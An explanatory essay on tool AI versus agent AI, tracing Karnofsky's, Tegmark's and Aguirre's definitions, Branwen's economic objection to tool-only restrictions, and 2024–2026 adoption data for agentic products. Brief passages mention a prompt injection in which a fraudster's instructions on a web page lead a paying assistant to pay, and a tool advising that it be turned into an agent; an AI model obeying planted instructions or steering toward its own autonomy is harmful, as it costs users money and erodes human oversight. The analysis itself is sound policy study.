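# Agentic language models and the economic objection to campaigning for tool-only AI

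## What tool AI is, and who wants AI limited to it

Tool AI gives information or options to a person, who then decides and acts. Agent AI chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A route planner is tool AI, while a system that also drove the car to the destination would be agent AI. *Tool AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that even a very capable AI could be much safer if it only gave advice.

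Several advocates of AI safety have since proposed that the world build tools instead of agents, or at least instead of the most capable agents. A binding rule of that kind is a tool-only restriction. The usual objection is that such a restriction would not last, because people will pay more for a system that does a job than for one that explains how to do it. For years, both sides were arguing about systems that did not yet exist. Companies now sell agentic products, in which a language model acts through software by running code, browsing or sending messages, so there is now some evidence relevant to the debate.

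### How a language model comes to act

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the predictions on an enormous body of existing text. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting system is surprisingly general. (Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and the head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.) However, such a system outputs only text.

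Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn reward. For a chatbot, the reward may come from people who rate its answers or from a check on whether it completed a task.

Suppose a traveller tells an AI travel assistant that she has to be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday. One version of the assistant lists five flights with times and prices, and she buys one herself. Another version picks the flight, enters her passport details, pays with her card and forwards the receipt. Both versions can use the same language model, but they differ in their scaffold, the ordinary software around the model. The scaffold gives the model a list of available actions, such as searching for flights, filling in a form or paying, and the model produces text that names one of them. The scaffold then carries out that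 action, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the output signals that the task is finished.

A travel assistant is a tool if "search" is the only action on its list. If the list also includes "pay", the assistant is an agent, unless the programmer adds an approval step, where the system must wait for a person to accept an action before the scaffold carries it out. An assistant that fills in the whole booking and then waits for one click is a borderline case. How close it is to being an agent depends partly on whether the traveller reads what she is approving.

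Developers can apply reinforcement learning to this whole loop, for instance by rewarding the model whenever it buys the right ticket on a simulated airline site. They have reason to, because small error rates compound over long tasks. Aguirre calculates that a model must succeed at each step of a 20-step task about 97% of the time to complete the whole task about half the time (0.97 to the power of 20 is 0.54). He attributes the tool-like character of general AI systems up to early 2025 partly to design, but largely to the systems not being competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions.

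### Report or execute

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky drew his distinction while explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals in harmony with human ones. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone launched such an AI, even with goals that a hundred experts had checked, and he thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. His model for it was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

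He had already written the idea out as a short program in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, which the two published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). The program runs through every possible action *a*. For each, a prediction function *f* uses a fixed body of data *D* to estimate what would happen, and a function *U*, built from what the user asked for, scores the predicted outcome. The program keeps the action with the highest score:

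A = argmax U(f(a, D)), taken over all possible actions a.

A tool and an agent follow the same instructions until the last one, when the tool reports the top-ranked action, A, with its likely consequences and the runners-up, while the agent executes A. In this account, a tool is therefore no less intelligent than an agent. In the travel example, the actions are the available flights and *U* stands for the traveller's wishes about price and time. The tool displays the best flight, and the agent buys it. Karnofsky allowed a tool a small, predetermined set of safe actions for gathering data, so searching for flights does not make the tool an agent.

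Karnofsky thought that a tool of this sort could still do harm. It would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to seize control of the world than about the program itself. But he claimed that the program would have no aim of its own and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. Tallinn suspected that the real dangers lay in the prediction function, which might need to do alarming things to answer a hard question. He also asked whether it wouldn't be trivial to add a "main loop" that queried the predictor repeatedly in pursuit of some goal. Karnofsky replied that it probably would be, but he doubted that people would want to. He compared it to hooking Google Maps up to a car, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

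Tallinn's main loop is a fair description of a modern scaffold, but the rest of the picture fits language models less well. Karnofsky's case depends on a programmer being able to separate calculating from executing, and nobody can point to where a language model's weights score candidate actions. Calculating and executing remain separate at the model's output, because a chosen action is only text until the scaffold carries it out. Karnofsky's distinction therefore still sorts products into tools and agents, but it doesn't provide the transparent view of the machine's reasoning that he hoped for.

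### Control in place of inaction

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses the term "tool AI" differently. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues against a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level. He proposes building tool AI instead, which he defines as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". This definition does not depend on whether a person or the AI takes the action. His examples include autonomous driving and today's military AI, which he counts as a tool because commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. Tegmark thus presents as a benefit of tool AI the hookup that Karnofsky, thirteen years earlier, thought no reasonable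 person would want.

One reader of the essay asked Tegmark about arguments that tool AI only looks safer. Tegmark answered that he had defined tool AI specifically as controllable. An AI without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the safety standards he wants, and its makers would bear the burden of proof, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. The reader replied that this stretches the word "tool", which makes most people think of something like a hammer that does nothing by itself. Tegmark's definition would also cover a system that operates independently, so long as somebody could in some sense control it. The reader therefore considered "tool AI" a confusing new label for what researchers already called safe, aligned or controllable AI. Another reader observed that a single question could lead an obliging assistant to hand over the code for something far worse, and Tegmark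 accepted that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted assistants too.

Tegmark's answers are consistent, but they support the complaint about the word "tool". He distinguishes AI that people can demonstrably control from AI that they can't. That standard could permit many agents and exclude a sufficiently powerful system that only answers questions.

Aguirre describes AI systems by their autonomy, generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He treats autonomy as a spectrum, from passive systems that inform a user to systems that act with little oversight. He sees the gravest danger in systems that are high in all three properties, a combination he regards as so far unique to humans. Tool AI avoids that combination and stays under human control. This means that people remain centrally involved and do not hand over key decisions, and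 that any autonomy comes with a guarantee, consisting of a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. His examples of tool AI include "competent but narrow and controllable agents".

The table compares the three definitions. Tegmark himself classified cars and AGI, and Aguirre himself classified cars, limited assistants, passive systems and AGI. Each of the other entries applies a definition to a case its author did not discuss.

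| System | Karnofsky | Tegmark | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that lists flights | Tool | Tool, if controllable | Tool: passive |
| Assistant that books flights unasked | Agent | Tool, if controllable | Outside the danger zone while its abilities stay limited |
| Self-driving car | Agent | Tool | Autonomous but narrow: existing regulation is enough |
| Highly capable, general system that only answers | Tool | Tool only if its makers can show control | Passive: lighter liability, but needs care |
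| AGI acting on its own | Agent | Not a tool, since nobody knows how to control it | Inside the danger zone |

The booking assistant is the most important row because it resembles what companies have been selling. People who say agentic products have already made tool AI obsolete are using "tool" roughly as Karnofsky did. Tegmark could call the same products tools if someone had shown that they were controllable. The distinction between advising and acting is more useful for asking what markets do to AI that waits for people, since a controllable system need not wait for them.

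Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The two travel assistants show why, since they differ by one entry in a list of permitted actions.

### What the campaigns ask for

Karnofsky recommended tool AI as a design, not as a legal requirement. He expected it to be the default, since practically all software he knew of could run as a tool. The demands for binding rules came later, mostly from people connected with the Future of Life Institute.

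Tegmark asks each country to adopt national safety standards for AI and to permit every AI tool that meets them. The standards would be tiered, with little or no regulation for low-risk tools and more for those that could do greater harm. For the top tier, he wants numerical risk limits like those regulators already set in other industries, and cites a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour for jet engines and a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year for nuclear reactors. AGI would stay on hold, like an unapproved drug, until its makers could show that they can control it. For potentially uncontrollable systems, the standards would cover development as well as sale. He expects governments to adopt such standards out of self-interest and coordinate afterwards, with the US and China eventually pressing other countries to follow. His critics have written at length about whether competition would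 let governments do this.

Aguirre wants governments to prevent the development of full AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability across all domains). His proposed measures include limits on computing power and stricter legal liability. Weak, narrow or passive systems would face lighter rules. He leaves open that humanity may later decide to go further, after deliberating and developing the science to do so safely. Of the published proposals, his comes closest to a tool-only restriction, in the version that forbids agent AI only above some level of capability, so a modest booking assistant would remain legal.

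*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is broader and, on this subject, milder. A coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin (2026) in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, the institute's announcement of 4 March. Most of its 33 principles concern other subjects, such as monopolies, children, privacy and the liability of companies. More than 900 individuals have signed, from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon, together with 313 organisations. Signing is agreement only with the "spirit" of the principles, according to a line above them in the version issued as a document, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

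For "highly autonomous AI systems where controllability is not obvious", *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for review before development and for independent oversight with real authority to understand, prohibit and override them. Industry self-regulation would not count. Other principles call for an off-switch on powerful systems and rule out designs that could replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. None of these principles forbids agent AI, and the opening one provides for delegation, stating that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A traveller who tells an assistant to book whatever is cheapest has made that choice. The preamble does praise "trustworthy and controllable AI tools", but it uses "tools" in Tegmark's sense.

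In the opinion poll published with the principles, 80% of 1,004 likely American voters chose humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. The poll does not measure how many of the 80% would give up an AI assistant that books flights.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 makes a different demand, a prohibition on superintelligence. This would limit how capable an AI may become, whereas a tool-only restriction limits what AI may do without a person's approval. The booking assistant would violate a strict tool-only restriction but not a ban on superintelligence, while an advice-only system far beyond human ability would violate only the ban. The two demands are easy to confuse, especially because the declaration also has a clause on superintelligence, which would bar its development until there is strong public support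 and broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely and controllably.

### The objection

According to the competitiveness objection, tool-only AI loses to agent AI in markets and between states, so a restriction to tools will not last. Its best-known statement is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen's economic claim is that buyers prefer systems that act, because human steps are slow and costly. A firm that arranges a thousand trips a month with the listing assistant still pays somebody to choose and book each one, while a rival with the booking assistant does not. Branwen's intelligence claim is that systems able to act also become better at learning and answering, in which case a tool would eventually give worse advice as well as slower service. States face a similar choice, since a government that keeps its AI waiting for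 human approval may fear one that does not.

Tallinn raised a form of this objection in 2011, when he asked about the strategic pressure on rival groups to cut the time their systems spend waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly relevant, because whoever switched on the first such system would probably have won already. A year later, when others argued that people would build agents to outrace their competitors, Karnofsky replied that this was a reason for security measures to stop anyone from launching unsafe agents. He was using the objection to argue for restriction, although most people who raise it argue that restriction is futile.

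The main AI companies have moved quickly since 2024 to products that take actions. Does that move confirm the competitiveness objection, or does it have other causes? Does it weaken or strengthen the case for campaigning to limit AI to tools?

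## Restating the economic-pressure argument as claims that can be checked

A commenter on the LessWrong post *AGI isn't just a technology* says the objection was right because language models keep gaining agency under competitive and economic pressure, as predicted. Whether the commenter is correct depends on which prediction they mean. Branwen makes several in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and some could come true while others fail.

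The "want" in Branwen's title is a figure of speech. The pressure he describes acts on the people who build and buy AI, and it would exist even if no AI system wanted anything. A LessWrong post with a similar name, *Tools want to become agents*, makes a different argument. In its scenario, someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This worry is about the content of the tool's advice, so it would apply even to a tool with no competitors.

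### What buyers pay for

Branwen's economic claim starts from the premise that people want results from a system and settle for advice while nobody sells those results. Someone who asks a route planner for directions wants to be at the destination, and someone who asks which stock to buy wants the profit.

Putting a person between the advice and the result also slows decisions and requires staff. In high-frequency trading, software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, no improvement to the software can make the whole process more than twice as fast. According to Branwen, the US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there are signs that the overseers are starting to approve decisions without scrutiny.

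People also make mistakes. Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the human players left most of the play to the programs and chose among their suggestions. From about 2007, he writes, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He adds that people who only approve a machine's choices lose the skill to check them, as happens to drivers who follow satellite navigation.

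Chess suits this argument unusually well because every game has a clear result and a bad move hurts only the player. Branwen's airline example is weaker because accident records leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. He notes that human error now causes most airline accidents, and doubts whether a human pilot makes a flight safer on balance, but the records alone cannot show whether he is right.

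Branwen qualifies his claim in two ways that people who cite him often leave out. He expects buyers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". He also writes that unusual situations, regulation, and fear of rare disasters or of failures that hit many systems at once "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he expects the pressure to remain. His claim is therefore about a tendency among buyers who are free to choose.

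### Amdahl's law and the reviewer

Branwen supports the point about delay with Amdahl's law, which goes back to *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), a paper by the computer designer Gene Amdahl. The law gives the overall gain from making one part of a process faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here *f* is the share of the original time that the faster part used to take, and *s* is how many times faster it has become. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before. However large *s* grows, the speed-up never exceeds 1 / (1 − f). (Branwen slips slightly here. He writes that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by no more than 10%, but the formula gives 11%.)

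Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, of which 50 are work and 10 are human review. If an AI system does the work 50 times faster, the work takes one minute and the review still takes ten, so the whole job is about 5.5 times faster. Even an infinitely fast system would make it only 6 times faster. But if a person reviews only one job in ten, review adds an average of one minute per job. The average job then takes two minutes, one for work and one for review, which is 30 times faster.

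The table gives the average minutes per job at three working speeds.

| Speed of the work | Every job reviewed | One job in ten reviewed | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 60 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 times faster | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| 50 times faster | 11 | 2 | 1 |

At the original speed, dropping the review saves a sixth of the time. Once the work is 50 times faster, dropping it saves ten elevenths, because the review takes as long as before and now accounts for nearly all the time. This is what Branwen means when he says that the gain from replacing the human grows as the AI improves, until it may justify an AI that is worse in other respects.

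The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the same formula to the use of AI in chip design, points out that steps in real work often overlap. In the example, the system can begin the next job while the reviewer is still checking the last one, so the firm finishes a job every 10 minutes instead of every 11. With ten reviewers, it finishes one every minute. Each job still takes 11 minutes from start to finish, but a firm that can wait that long can handle as many jobs as it likes by paying more reviewers.

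The cost of an approval step depends on the business. A travel agency whose bookings can wait an hour pays for ten minutes of a reviewer's time per booking. A high-frequency trader loses the trade by waiting, however many reviewers it hires. If the economic claim is right, approval steps should disappear first where delay is expensive, and elsewhere only when reviewers' wages are a large part of the cost of the job.

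### The cost of a missed error

The table counts minutes and nothing else, so it treats an unreviewed job as if it were as good as a reviewed one. Let *p* be the probability that a job contains a mistake the reviewer would have caught, *L* the loss if that mistake goes through, and *c* the cost of the review. Skipping the review pays only if

p × L < c

In the example, *c* is ten minutes of a reviewer's pay. If one job in a hundred contains such a mistake, skipping the review saves money as long as the average mistake costs less than 1,000 minutes' pay, or about 17 hours' pay. If only one in a thousand does, the limit rises to about 167 hours' pay, roughly a month's full-time wages. A flight booked for the wrong day would usually fall below either limit, but paying a company's wages into the wrong accounts might exceed both. A reviewer who has lost the skill to check, or who introduces mistakes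 as the chess players did, catches less and so lowers *p*.

If skipping the review is worthwhile for one job, it is worthwhile for every job of the same kind. The main reason to review one in ten anyway is to estimate *p*. A sample also catches recurring mistakes, on average by the tenth job that contains them. But it misses nine in ten isolated mistakes and provides little information about disasters. A firm that reviews 1,000 jobs and finds nothing wrong cannot tell whether a catastrophic error occurs once in 10,000 jobs or once in a million. When *L* is enormous, that difference determines whether the review is worth its cost, so fear of rare disasters can delay adoption even if the ordinary results look excellent.

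Because small error rates compound, as in Aguirre's 20-step task, long tasks need repeated checks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a formula for how often. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and a firm wants each unreviewed stretch to have at least an 80% chance of being error-free, a person must check every 22 steps. With 99.9% reliability per step, a check every 223 steps is enough. More reliable agents therefore need fewer checks per task, but tasks ten times as long would bring the number back up.

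Liang concludes that human effort stays proportional to the size of the task until an agent can handle the task entirely, and admits that this follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Liang's claim that review can shrink when software can check the result is more useful for testing Branwen. Software can check code that comes with tests and mathematics that comes with formal proofs. A routine business report has no such check, so someone still has to read it, even if the agent seldom gets it wrong. Approval steps should therefore disappear from well-tested code before reports.

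The inequality also depends on who bears the loss. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. In their model, the cost of verification is the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the quality of the work to show, divided by the reviewer's experience. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of verification, so more and more tasks become cheap to hand to an agent and too expensive to check. It is "privately rational" for firms to use unchecked agents on these tasks, because they keep the gains while other people carry part of the risk. A liability law that makes the firm pay for the damage raises the *L* that the firm faces, which makes some reviews worth their cost again.

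Law is therefore part of Branwen's economic claim, as well as something that can override it. Catalini and colleagues also expect the pressure to reinforce itself. If agents do the work that junior staff used to learn from, fewer people gain the experience that lowers the cost of checking. All of this follows from cost curves that the paper assumes, so it shows how unreviewed use could spread, but not how fast.

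Branwen's example of a missed error is the debacle at Knight Capital, a trading firm, which did not surprise him. He reasons that no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop, and that having so few makes it hard to find a fault before the losses mount. If he is right, competition can remove human reviewers even where a single mistake is ruinous.

### Acting as a way of learning

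Branwen's claim about intelligence would matter even to a buyer who was happy to carry out every action themselves, because it concerns the quality of the advice.

He uses "action" very broadly, for any choice a system makes about its own computation, its data or its surroundings. An attention mechanism lets a neural network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, and other designs let it compute for longer on hard questions or look things up in an external memory. During training, a system can select which examples to train on and how strongly to adjust its weights after each one. Software can also search for better network designs.

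The clearest gains come from letting a system choose its own data. Suppose a system has to find the point on a line where "no" changes to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. If it learns from randomly chosen points, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can choose the points, it can test the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat this on the remaining half, finishing after about ten tests. Few real problems are this simple, but the example shows why a system that chooses its own data can need far less of it.

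Branwen's main example of learning from a wider environment is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level. Self-play led it to positions that no human game had contained. Branwen argues that records of expert behaviour always have such gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes, so the records never show how to respond to them. The problem is harder for a robot arm, because random movements would almost never grip an object, and a fixed collection of them would contain hardly any successes to learn from.

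A tool-only restriction would leave most of these methods alone. Attention and longer computation happen inside the system and affect nobody until it produces an answer. AlphaGo could show its best move to a human player, who would then decide whether to play it. Branwen also mentions YouTube, which used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. Its lead developer called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and the improved system still recommended videos. A company can thus train a system by letting it act in a simulation or a game, then sell a product that only advises. Branwen warns that such a product might be less safe than it looks, because a planner good enough to give excellent advice may also come up with dangerous intermediate steps.

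The restriction would prevent AI from learning from real-world actions it takes without human approval. A travel assistant that buys thousands of tickets learns which airline sites lose the seat at the payment page. An assistant that only lists flights would have to rely on travellers to report this, and most wouldn't bother. In Branwen's example of tool AI in medicine, the AI suggests drugs and doctors run the trials, whose results could also serve as training data. A tool can learn from experiments, but it depends on people to carry them out. This dependence limits it most where there are few human records and an agent could run many cheap trials.

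Branwen also concedes that systems that learn through action are harder to build, may need far more computation to train and sometimes need more data. He still expects them to end up better, with an advantage that probably grows as hardware improves.

### The short proof

Branwen offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can decline to take any action except communicating, and by doing so it turns itself into a tool. Where acting is no help, it performs as well as the tool, and where acting helps, it can do better. If *T* is the set of strategies open to the tool, *A* the larger set open to the agent, and *V* the value of a strategy, then

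max V over A ≥ max V over T

The inequality is correct, since adding options cannot lower the value of the best one. But the two sides can be equal, and Branwen notes that a reader could accept the proof and still think agents no more intelligent than tools. He also requires that the agent have enough data to learn to stop acting where its actions don't help. Where they do help, it must look far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring.

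The argument depends mostly on these conditions, because a customer gets the strategy that training actually produced, which may be well short of the best one available. Suppose that buying a ticket unasked saves the traveller ten minutes, compared with providing a plain list of flights, in nine requests out of ten. In the tenth, the assistant should have asked a question first, and the traveller spends two hours undoing the purchase. An assistant that always recognises when to ask saves an average of nine minutes per request. One that buys every time, though it is also able to decline, saves the same nine minutes but adds an average of twelve minutes of corrections, so the traveller is three minutes worse off than with the list. To break even, an assistant has to recognise at least a quarter of the requests on which it should hold back.

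The proof also takes *V* as given. The inequality holds only for the value chosen, so an agent that is better for its buyer may still be worse for everyone else. The proof does not account for other people exploiting the extra options. If a fraudster plants instructions on a web page, an assistant with access to a credit card may follow them and pay. A buyer who fears this has a reason to prefer an assistant that cannot pay over one that can pay but is willing to decline.

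Finally, the comparison assumes that the agent has all the tool's capabilities. Developers work within budgets, and computing power used to teach a system to act is not available for teaching it to predict.

### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks most of the computing power should go into prediction. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he compares a language model to a forklift. Barak is much weaker than a champion weightlifter, but he can lift more than she can if he drives a forklift, and the forklift has no plans of its own. In the same way, a model trained to continue text could provide intelligence to a person or an AI agent that uses it.

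Barak responds to Branwen's essay in the discussion under the post. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he does not claim that an economy restricted to tools would get the same benefits. He disputes only where the intelligence comes from. He argues that a developer who wants to adjust a model trillions of times cannot have it act and wait for a reward each time. He mentions 3.6 trillion adjustments, which would take a single system about 114,000 years at one action per second, although many copies running at once would shorten that. Prediction on static data avoids the wait because the text already exists. Barak therefore describes an agent built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as a predictor that accounts for 99.9% of the computing power, with thin layers of further training and instructions on top. On this view tools and agents specialise,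 with very large static models supplying most of the intelligence and agents built on them taking actions.

Barak's reply weakens the intelligence claim. A system can learn a lot without acting, partly because its training text records what people learned by acting. The reply is weaker where no such record exists, as with AlphaGo's new positions. The 99.9% figure also measures where the computing power went, which may differ from where the useful abilities came from. A small amount of final training could add something the predictor lacks, such as checking whether a step has worked. The figure also describes the models of 2023, and would fall if developers spent a larger share on reinforcement learning.

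The same figure supports the economic claim. If only a thousandth of the computing power goes into making a predictor act, a company that sells advice has already paid for almost everything it needs to sell actions. One commenter told Barak that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competitive pressure pushes people to do it. Barak did not dispute this. He and Branwen could both be right if most of the intelligence comes from tools but customers buy agents.

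### Five predictions

Branwen's qualifications make his argument reasonable but hard to refute, since law or fear of disaster could explain why any buyer sticks with tool-only AI. Testing the argument requires deciding beforehand what would count against it. The table lists what would count against each of five predictions that people often treat as one.

| Prediction | Part of the objection | What would count against it |
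|---|---|---|
| Products gain the power to act | Economic claim | Sellers keep actions such as paying, sending messages and running code out of their products, although the law allows them and the models perform them reliably |
| Approval steps disappear | Economic claim | Customers go on approving each action even where a missed error would cost them less than the review |
| Acting improves answers | Intelligence claim | With equal computing power, systems that learn by acting answer questions no better than systems trained only on existing data |
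| Tool-only rivals lose buyers | Both claims | Products that only advise keep their customers when agents of similar quality and price are on sale |
| A binding rule fails | Competitiveness objection as a whole | A tool-only restriction stays in force for years, and few people break it, although many would pay for what it forbids |

The predictions are separate. The first can come true without the second, because a product can gain the power to run code and still ask its user before every command. Sellers might also add actions because investors expect them to, before any buyer asks for them. For the third prediction, evidence would count against a tool-only restriction only if it showed that a product has to act after it goes on sale. Evidence that acting during training improves answers would not show that.

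The prediction that a binding rule will fail is much stronger than the other four, which describe what people choose when they are free to. It implies that governments cannot stop those choices, or will not keep trying. It therefore needs further premises, for example that violations are hard to detect, that penalties are too small, or that a state will drop the rule for fear of a rival that never adopted it. Branwen's essay does not supply these premises, and his remark that legal regulation may stop the adoption of agents counts against the prediction.

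The 60-minute job shows how much depends on these premises. A firm that reviews one job in ten instead of every job saves nine minutes' pay per job, or 150 hours' pay on 1,000 jobs a month. If a law required a review of every job and inspectors had a one-in-twenty chance of catching a violation in any month, a fine above 3,000 hours' pay would, on average, cost the firm more than it saved. With a smaller fine or a lower chance of detection, the firm would be better off breaking the law. Evidence from markets without such a law can show how large the saving is, but not how likely detection would be or whether a government would keep the fine.

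## Measuring how far AI products have become agents since 2024

A company could turn the travel assistant into an agent overnight by adding "pay" to its list of actions, but this might have little effect. Perhaps one customer in fifty would switch the feature on, most of those customers would still approve every purchase, and each booking would take the software twenty seconds. A count of product launches would then show a big change, even though sales, approval settings and working time had barely changed.

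Measuring how far AI products have become agents requires tracking four things: what the products can do, how much people use and pay for them, how often people let them act without approval, and how long they work alone. Much of the most detailed data comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models and holds records that outsiders cannot collect. But Anthropic also sells agents, and in October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public, so it benefits from figures that show customers trusting its products with more work.

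### What products can do

The change is easiest to follow in software. Completion tools such as GitHub's Copilot are tool AI because they suggest code while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion. A coding agent takes on a whole task. It reads the project's files, writes changes, runs commands to test them and tries again if a test fails. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The products they used most often included Claude Code (79%), Copilot (59%), which now has an agent mode, and OpenAI's Codex (about half).

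Anthropic's products moved from code to office work in under a year. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) is the source for most of the dates below, which it takes from the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares. Claude Code's general release date comes from a fundraising announcement (Anthropic, 2026), and the Amazon entry comes from PPC Land, the marketing news site Rijo founded.

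| Date | Product | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Code, early preview | Plans, writes, tests and debugs code across a whole project |
| May 2025 | Claude Code, general release | The same abilities, for the general public |
| November 2025 | Amazon's Ads Agent | Creates advertising campaigns from a description in ordinary language |
| January 2026 | Claude Cowork, early preview | Reads files, operates office applications and carries out tasks with many steps |
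| September 2026 | Cowork starts to merge with the Claude chatbot | Lets a user go from a question to a many-step task in one conversation |

The merger gives people who came for a chatbot access to an agent, so the number of people with access can jump without anyone delegating more work.

A product launch is also weak evidence if what launched is an agent only in name. Amazon's Ads Agent is an agent only if it can start spending money on a campaign without the advertiser's approval. Wu and colleagues included conversational AI used for coding among the "agents" their respondents could choose, and 55% chose it, but a chatbot that returns code for the user to paste elsewhere is a tool.

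Researchers also define agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter definition that covers only systems that can autonomously plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. A travel assistant that fills in a booking and waits for the user to click is an agent under Anthropic's definition but might not be under McKinsey's.

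By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, and it becomes an agent only when the user turns the approvals off. The list of launches therefore shows that companies have built and sold the ability to act, but not how many customers use it.

### Use and revenue

More developers use coding agents than a year ago, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using agents. In an April 2026 follow-up, 59% did. The follow-up had fewer respondents, however, and a different mix of respondents could account for part of the rise.

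Large companies are adopting agents faster than smaller ones. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, meaning it had gone beyond experiments and pilots in at least one business function. A year earlier, the share was 27%. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22%.

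The figure for large organisations is based on 595 answers. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a rise of 13 points is unlikely to be chance alone. But the survey counts respondents rather than firms, and each respondent judges what "scaling" means. A bank that uses an agent only on its IT help desk could count as scaling agents. When asked about use across the whole organisation, about 20% of all respondents reported scaling agents, a similar share reported scaling coding agents, and 47% reported scaling chatbots, which mostly answer questions rather than act.

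A company's total revenue is a less precise measure of agent use, because it includes revenue from customers who only chat. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Revenue from a single agent is more informative. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's run-rate revenue was above $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year. The number of weekly users had also doubled.

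A run-rate projects recent revenue over a whole year, for example by multiplying one month's revenue by 12, so a run-rate of $2.5 billion is about $208 million a month. Anthropic's total revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first, or nearly $1.6 billion a month. On these numbers, Claude Code brought in about 13% of Anthropic's revenue early in the year. The true share was probably somewhat higher, since total revenue was rising and the Claude Code figure dates from the middle of the quarter.

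That percentage leaves out the agents that other companies build on Claude and pay for separately, so agents as a whole must account for more. Revenue also tracks how much computing customers use, not how much work they delegate. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. An agent has to read the results of each action before choosing the next, so one delegated task can cost far more than one question. Anthropic claims in its prospectus that its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with the previous one. A customer who kept delegating the same tasks would therefore spend about 40% less, and the revenue figures would wrongly suggest that the customer's use had fallen.

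The writer Ed Zitron doubted an earlier self-reported run-rate of $30 billion for Anthropic as a whole. In a May post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) replied that Anthropic gave such figures when announcing investments, where lying would be securities fraud, and that its prospectus would reveal the real numbers anyway. The prospectus has since shown second-quarter revenue that comes to $46.4 billion when multiplied by four, which is consistent with the $47 billion run-rate at the time of his post. This check covers only Anthropic's total revenue, so the Claude Code figure still depends on how the company divides its revenue between products.

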